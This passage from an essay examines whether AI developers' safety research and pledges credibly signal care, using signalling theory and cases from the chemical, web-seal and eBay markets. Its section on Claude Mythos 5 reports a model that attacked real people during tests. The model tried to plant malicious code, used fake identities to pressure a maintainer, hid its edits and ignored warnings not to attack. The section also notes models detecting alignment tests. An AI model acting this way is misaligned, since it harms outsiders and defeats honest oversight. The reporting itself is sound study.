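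The wording of the questions also seems to have mattered. The four costless threats should have been equally believable, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than the effect of a high cost for every kind of cost except reducible costs. The study also concerned war between unnamed countries, with the cost stated as a number. A hospital comparing AI developers has no such number, so the results are only a rough guide to what it would believe.

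### Turning down business

A developer can also give up sales instead of funding research. Forgone sales are harder to fake than a research budget in one respect, because a developer can't create them by relabeling existing work. Unlike research, they also produce no useful findings. But outsiders have to estimate how much the developer would have earned and work out why it gave up the sales.

CSET's example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. In CSET's account, Anthropic gave up possible revenue to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to provoke, and this made its commitment to safety more credible. CSET classed the lost revenue as an installment cost. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so the report's praise for a competitor is harder to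 dismiss as promotion.

Amodei later said that Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT existed and lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. But few people expected a chatbot to become so popular so quickly, so Anthropic may have thought at the time that it was giving up much less than it did. A young company could also have had ordinary reasons to wait, such as a shortage of chips or a product that wasn't ready for millions of users. CSET says that Anthropic wasn't trying to win a larger market share later, but this assumes the motive that the delay was supposed to reveal.

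In April 2026, Anthropic held back another model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. DGI's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that the company published a 244-page report on the model but gave access only to selected technology partners, so that defenders could prepare. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus describes this as a promotional routine of "scare, hype" and eventual release that AI companies have used for seven years. Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, to the public in June. That fits Marcus's explanation, but a careful company would also release a model once it had better safeguards.

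Anthropic's refusal to allow unrestricted military use of Claude is stronger evidence, because the company knew much of the cost in advance. In February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic a deadline to reverse its decision. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that week that the possible consequences included being designated a supply chain risk. Amodei replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. *Anthropic Has a Strong Legal Case Against Trump's DoD* (Drew, 2026) reports that by March the Defense Department had made that designation and cut off commercial ties.

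The contract was a small part of the loss, because the designation threatened far more of Anthropic's business. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to Anthropic and three other developers had a ceiling of $200 million, a third of the reward in the running example. Anthropic's competitors faced the same pressure but responded differently. xAI agreed to let the military use its models in classified systems, while Sam Altman said OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic but that he still hoped to reach a deal.

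Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, called Anthropic's stand principled and admirable. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, accused Amodei of wanting to "personally control the US Military". If Michael is right, the refusal reflects a desire for power more than concern about harm. The journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out that Anthropic would not have been in this position if it had never prepared its systems for classified work.

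The Future of Life Institute's panel also criticized that military work, citing a reported link between Claude and a strike that killed many civilians at a school. When reporters asked Amodei about the strike, he said he didn't know how the military had used the system. He maintained the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

At best, the refusal shows that Anthropic would lose money to prevent two uses of its models, domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It is weaker evidence of how the company would act if a rival were about to overtake it and its own model needed another six months of safety work.

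### Promises to pause

AI developers had already made promises about that situation. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. In Quek's terms, the company had tied its hands, because breaking its word would have damaged its reputation.

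On 24 February 2026, the same week as the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic replaced that commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company's published safety goals are "not hard commitments". Anthropic still promises to follow the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

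Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In its announcement of the change (2026), Anthropic also said that its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate the idea of such policies, gave another reason. According to Transformer, he wrote that the old commitments pressured staff to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments.

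Karnofsky's point applies to contingent costs in general. A developer can avoid these costs by being careful, but also by not finding out that it has crossed the threshold that triggers them. A developer that promises to pause above some level of danger has a reason to measure danger leniently, unless somebody else does the measuring.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute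 has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its panellists share its concerns. But Anthropic's own documents confirm what the institute says about the company.

Hashim argues that "will not" would be more accurate than "cannot". Anthropic could have kept its promise and accepted the loss, and the promise was informative only if people believed Anthropic would do that. Anthropic did keep the part of the policy that came due. It introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 and says it could do so at reasonable cost. But it changed the promise before keeping it became expensive.

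A company faces less punishment for changing a promise early than for breaking it. Anthropic rewrote its policy before the situation arose, so it never had to choose between pausing and openly going back on its word. Readers discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum post about the change, disagreed about whether the original pledge had been unilateral. When people can't agree on what a company promised, they are unlikely to punish it much for doing something else. The Future of Life Institute's panel sharply criticised the retreat, but Anthropic's overall grade in July was still C+, the highest of the nine companies graded.

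### When a promise to go slower pays

Anthropic's argument assumes that its rivals would keep the same speed if it paused. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which they wouldn't. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building artificial general intelligence first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. With more firms in the race, each puts a larger share into speed. But if one firm can credibly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

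In the model, firms also keep racing when their number exceeds a critical level, even though the expected value of achieving artificial general intelligence then turns from positive to negative for each firm. Dziuda explains, in an article from her own Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. A firm that races in this model may therefore be well aware of the danger.

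Experience with the pause pledges doesn't settle whether rivals would slow down. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, which suggests that competitors respond to some extent. But no pledge led to a pause, and because developers can rewrite their own policies, these aren't the credible commitments that the model requires. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that these offers apply only if other leading companies stop at the same time, and that no company has committed to move first.

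Offers like these are weak evidence of care in any case. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may support regulation because common rules relieve them of the pressure to keep up with rivals. Similarly, a firm that cares only about profit might make a binding promise to slow down, because the promise can be profitable if it changes what competitors do. Outsiders would learn little about the firm's motives, but they would know more about what it was going to do, even if its leaders or their aims later changed.

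A promise binds a developer only if someone else has the power to enforce it. A commenter on *When AI builds itself*, a post about Anthropic's views on slowing down, proposed that anyone who gave the company $100 billion within a week should get the right to sue if it broke or changed its safety policy within five years. That offer would cost a developer that expected to weaken its policy much more than one that meant to keep it, and the developer couldn't avoid the cost by rewriting the policy early. But investors with $100 billion in a developer profit when it moves fast, so they might well choose not to sue.

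## Which firms imitate, in AI and in older industries

Some rich AI companies don't appear careful about safety, which is odd if any rich company can buy that appearance. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI lacks a meaningful safety team, shows no sign of continuing work on risks to humanity's survival, and has "gaping holes" in its tests for dangerous abilities. DeepSeek and Mistral have not published a full safety framework, which explains which risks a developer looks for and what it will do about them.

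Imitation may be harder for these companies than outsiders suppose, because safety researchers may refuse to work for them or they may be in too much of a hurry to spare the chips. It may also be easy, and they don't bother because they would gain little from being believed. A safety team at another developer is decent evidence of care if difficulty is what stops these companies, but if they merely lack a reason to imitate, the team may show only that its owner had something to gain.

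A developer will meet a standard that requires spending *s* percentage points of its research budget on safety if and only if its reward *V* is at least *c* × *s*, where *c* is its net cost per point. If a developer falls short, outsiders can infer that *V* / *c* is less than *s*, but they can't tell whether *V* is small or *c* is large.

Suppose outsiders ask for 8 points. Neither of the two hypothetical developers below would go beyond 6, and falling short earns nothing, so both spend nothing for show. Then a large buyer, such as a health service, announces that it will contract only with developers that meet its safety standard. This adds $300 million to each developer's reward.

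| | Reward at first | Cost per point | Most it would spend at first | Most it would spend afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation is expensive | $600m | $100m | 6 points | 9 points |
| The reward is small | $180m | $30m | 6 points | 16 points |

The maximum number of points a developer would pay for rises by $300 million divided by its cost per point, so the buyer can work out that cost from the size of the rise. But the buyer has to choose its standard well. It will learn little if it asks for 8 points, because both developers will comply, whereas if it asks for 12, only the developer that can imitate cheaply will comply.

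This test works only if costs stay the same while the reward changes. A new government rule could make every developer compete for the same few hundred experienced researchers, which would raise the researchers' pay. Some developers that could have imitated cheaply before the rule would then choose not to, and outsiders would wrongly conclude that imitation had always been expensive for those developers. A contract open to only some developers would be a better test, because outsiders could compare them with the rest.

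### Surveys, documents and hostile customers

Nobody seems to have run such a test on AI developers, but signals that take very little effort to send offer a partial substitute. If a developer still doesn't send one, the reward for sending it is probably small. Answering the Future of Life Institute's survey looks like such a signal. It would take a few days of staff time, and the index gives credit for taking part, yet four of the nine companies, including xAI, did not return the survey.

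However, answering the survey may have been riskier than it looks. Its questions covered safety teams, whistleblowing policies and outside testing, so a company with little to report would have had to admit it or lie. Even if xAI valued a good reputation, it may have had less to lose by not responding.

Other evidence suggests that xAI does want people to think it careful. The institute lists it among the five developers that published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. xAI's framework has no procedure connecting a worrying test result to the decision to release a model. The institute also thinks that xAI's leaders, like those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, make reassuring public statements that don't match their companies' commercial conduct. A company that saw no reward in seeming careful probably wouldn't make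 such statements. xAI may see enough reward to justify a document and some public statements but too little to justify a research programme, although it may also have published the document just to comply with the law.

Recent events give developers some reason to think that a reputation for safety brings little reward, at least in Washington. Within days of Anthropic releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the model suspended on national security grounds, despite its added safeguards. An OpenAI model later faced similar restrictions. The department may have been reacting to the models' power, but Anthropic's reputation for safety evidently did not earn it lenient treatment. The Pentagon had already cut off Anthropic for refusing two military uses, while xAI accepted the military's terms. A reputation for restraint could therefore be a disadvantage in selling to the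 military.

Mistral's customers may be indifferent to whether it does safety research for a different reason. Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that customers can run and alter the models themselves. The company told Axios that this lets businesses build in the safety controls they need. Customers who agree have little reason to pay Mistral extra to do its own safety research.

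The reward may be growing. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said that companies showed little or no interest in its survey at first, but that more than half of them took part in 2026. "It shows that they care," he told Axios. The higher participation might also mean that a bad grade has become more embarrassing, which would encourage both careful and careless companies to answer.

### Papers and current harms

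If safety research is a reliable sign of care, developers that do more of it should cause less harm. The institute's grades for "Current Harms" are a rough check on this. In July 2026, Anthropic got a B−; Google DeepMind and OpenAI got a C; Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got a C−; DeepSeek and Meta got a D−; and Mistral and xAI got an F.

Anthropic also published the most alignment papers, but Meta, with nine papers, scored below Z.ai, which had none. Across all nine companies, the rank correlation between papers and grades is 0.83. Without Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, it falls to 0.35, which could easily be chance with only six companies. So nearly all the evidence comes from the gap between those three leading companies and the rest.

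Those three differ from the others in many ways besides their papers. They have highly capable models and large AI businesses, so they can afford more people to handle privacy, misuse and complaints, and work on any of these could raise their grades without help from alignment research. Size can also lower a grade. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides in which chatbots allegedly played a part, and a company whose chatbot has more users will have more such tragedies even if each conversation is equally safe. Nine companies are too few to separate these effects well.

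The grade is also a loose measure of harm. Four of its nine indicators are sets of benchmark tests. Others cover serious incidents and military use, but also precautions such as watermarking AI-generated content and making safeguards hard to remove by retraining the model. The retraining criterion counts against companies that publish their models' weights, and Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises open models. That can't fully explain Mistral's F, because the institute also found that the company did badly on safety benchmarks. The institute attributes Z.ai's rating largely to Chinese regulation, which suggests that a company can earn a respectable grade by obeying strict laws, even if its managers would have done less without them.

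The overall grades would be a worse measure, because they partly reflect safety research itself. The index has six domains, and two of the four indicators in its Existential Safety domain are a company's own technical research and its support for outside researchers. If all domains, and all indicators within each domain, had equal weight, research would make up a twelfth of the overall grade. Companies that did or supported more research would then get better grades even if their systems were no safer. The Current Harms grade avoids this direct overlap, but the seven reviewers who set it had also seen each company's research record, and a good record may have raised the grade they gave.

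### The attack by Claude Mythos 5

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so Anthropic's B− does not reflect what one of its models did the following month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether AI agents could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve hidden data. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

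In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI accepts part of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But Mythos 5 behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model overstepped in nine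 of 43 runs, and calls its conduct towards the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty".

Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated, so it might have made a mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by reconstructing the situation without internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more clarifications they added, the more Mythos 5 agreed, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every run with all 16 clarifications. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

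So a developer can publish more alignment research than any rival and still produce a model with a serious fault. In September Anthropic assessed four other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

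The failure does not show that Anthropic's research was useless, since nobody knows how its models would have behaved without it. It also does not show that developers with less research do better. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 similar simulated scenarios on eight models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
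|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The average is about 14% for Anthropic's five models and 13% for OpenAI's three, but Anthropic's individual models range from 0% to 60%. A hospital that knew Anthropic's research budget would therefore still know very little about the particular model it was buying.

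Anthropic's later models look far better in this table, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. They found suspicion of an alignment test in only 2% of the Mythos 5 runs they checked, and much more often in runs of the newer Anthropic models. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test may behave differently in real use. The results also depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's own reconstruction of a different incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is even harder to judge, because 89% of its runs included a statement that the results shown to it were fabricated.

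The cause matters for judging the developer. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, although they had no access to the training and call their evidence indirect. Anthropic did not find a single cause for the biased reasoning in its own incidents, but it did find signs that adding more alignment exercises to training reduces the problem. If that suspicion is right, the fault came from pursuing something customers pay for, a model that persists until the job is done. A careful developer could make that mistake too, though it would have more reason than a careless one to look for it.

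### What a failure reveals about motive

A failure should lower an outsider's opinion of a developer less when careful developers often fail too. An outsider might start out thinking a developer is as likely to be careful as careless. If 5% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones have such a failure, as with the accidents in the earlier example, the failure lowers the chance that this developer is careful from 50% to 14%. If the problem is so hard that 60% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones fail, the chance falls only to 43%.

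The second pair of figures may be more accurate for AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI, Meta and Google also had incidents in 2026 in which their models went after real targets. Those companies' grades on current harms range from C to D−, so this failure doesn't distinguish the better-graded companies from the worse.

Outsiders are also more likely to hear about failures at developers that give them access. AISI can switch off a developer's filters because it is a trusted testing partner. A developer that refused this kind of access could have a worse model but fewer publicly known failures. Counting known incidents, like counting public resignations, would therefore make developers look worse for being open.

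A developer's response to a failure is probably better evidence of its motive than the failure itself. Anthropic's early responses were mild. In August it said the AISI incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about testing AI agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). This emphasized how people test models rather than what Anthropic's own model had done. On 30 July it had similarly described three of its own incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have treated their environment as a simulation.

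Anthropic later withdrew that explanation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. It published the transcript of the incident it considered most worrying and agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. Anthropic published its October assessment of the AISI incident, which included the phrase about dishonesty, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

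That kind of disclosure would hurt a careless company, but Anthropic could not easily have stayed silent about the AISI incident. AISI published its own findings on the same day and would presumably have done so anyway. The four other incidents are better evidence, because Anthropic found them in its own records. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts, missed some incidents, and then searched roughly 481 million. A company that wanted to know as little as possible would not have repeated the search on that scale. Still, the attacks had reached real organisations, some of which might have traced them, and disclosing early often does a company less harm than being caught.

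### Responsible Care

There are too few AI companies to tell how often careless firms imitate careful ones. Older industries have more firms, longer records and, in some cases, independent measures of conduct.

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's main trade association later introduced Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution, accidents and other hazards. In its early years the programme did not require outside inspections or formally penalise members that fell short.

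Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical firms, using data on 3,606 plants belonging to 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the toxic emissions each plant had to report to the government by how poisonous the chemicals were, then calculated whether the plant was cleaner or dirtier than others of its size and industry. The firms that joined tended to be dirtier than comparable firms and afterwards improved more slowly than those that stayed out, so a customer who chose a supplier for its membership would, on average, have ended up with a dirtier one.

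Spence's inequality can explain this result. Without inspections or penalties, joining cost a dirty firm little more than it cost a clean one. After Bhopal, a dirty firm plausibly had more to gain from joining, since it had more to fear from new laws and angry neighbours. When costs are equal and the worse type gets the larger reward, the worse type is more likely to send the signal.

This is an interpretation, and the motives may have been more ordinary. Firms joined Responsible Care by belonging to the trade association, which also lobbied for them, and the larger and better-known firms had other reasons to belong. The programme may also have had benefits that don't appear in emissions data. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, in two papers from 2013, estimated that it raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% but reduced accidents. Membership can therefore be a useful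 sign of fewer accidents even if it is a misleading sign of low pollution. Similarly, an AI developer's safety programme might be good evidence about everyday errors but very weak evidence about catastrophes.

The chemical firms with worse records signed up to Responsible Care, whereas several of the AI companies with the worst grades on current harms, including xAI, have done almost no visible safety research. This may be because Responsible Care was cheaper than a research programme and began when the whole industry was under pressure after a disaster. If a lack of pressure keeps careless AI developers from imitating careful ones, a serious AI accident or a strict new law would prompt them to hire safety researchers quickly. Outsiders would then see more safety teams, but each team would be weaker evidence that its developer is careful.

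### Seals on websites and charity on eBay

In the 2000s, websites could also buy a much cheaper signal, a seal from TRUSTe meant to show that they respected visitors' privacy. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) compared sites that carried the seal with roughly half a million others, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for spam, unwanted software and similar abuses. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites with the seal untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the rest.

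A visitor who took the seal as reassurance was worse off than one with no information, but nearly 95% of the certified sites were still fine, so the seal was hardly proof of bad intent. Edelman blamed lax checking, since TRUSTe relied heavily on what sites said about themselves and a site with something to hide had more use for a seal than a famous shop did. The Better Business Bureau examined applicants for its own seal more closely, and the sites that carried it were slightly more trustworthy than average. The two seals looked equally reassuring on a web page, so a visitor could not tell which was more reliable without knowing how each organisation checked its applicants.

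A signal can also track good conduct without a strict examiner. On eBay, a seller could promise a share of the sale price to charity, and eBay's charity programme made sure the money arrived. In *Charity as a Substitute for Reputation* (2012), Daniel Elfenbein, Raymond Fisman and Brian McManus studied sellers who had listed the same product both with and without a donation. Buyers responded well to the donations, especially when the seller was new and had few reviews. Sellers who gave more heavily to charity also received fewer complaints, so buyers were generally right to trust them.

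The donation cost honest and dishonest sellers the same amount, but people who liked giving to charity probably minded it less, and they may also have been less inclined to cheat. This is the motive version of the single-crossing condition, and the donation worked as a signal even though a dishonest seller could have afforded it. Sellers also had to pay again at each sale. They could not pass off an existing expense as a gift, a safeguard that most research budgets lack.

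Environmental certification falls between the seals and the donations. ISO 14001 is an international standard for how a firm manages its effect on the environment. It sets no limit on pollution, but an outside auditor has to confirm that the firm follows its procedures. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,700 American facilities subject to air pollution law. After accounting for firms' choice of whether to seek certification, they found that it improved compliance with the law. This doesn't show that the better firms were the ones that joined. A regulator deciding which firms to inspect would want to know that too, because a certified firm could have improved a great deal and still be worse than uncertified ones.

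### From chemical plants to AI labs

Safety teams and published papers currently look more like Responsible Care than like ISO 14001. The developer decides what counts as safety research, reports the figures itself and faces no penalty for exaggerating unless a journalist or former employee exposes it. AISI's tests and METR's investigations are closer to an audit, although developers still largely decide how much access to give the testers. The older cases suggest that an outsider should ask who checked a safety programme before asking how large it is.

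The comparison has limits. A company could join Responsible Care or display a seal without changing anything it did, but even an insincere AI safety team may find real faults. AI safety research also costs far more than a seal, so the extreme result, in which the worst firms are the most likely to signal, may not apply to AI. eBay buyers could see within days whether an item had arrived as described, but the most serious AI failures are rare and may appear only after years of good behaviour.

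The biggest difference is in the available data. King and Lenox could discover that Responsible Care was misleading only because a 1986 law, also a response to Bhopal, required plants to report their toxic emissions in a standard form, whether or not they had joined the program. AI has no comparable public record of the harm that each developer's systems cause. Until it does, no one can do a similar study of AI companies, and a careless developer can set up a safety team with little risk that anyone will measure the difference between its research and its conduct.
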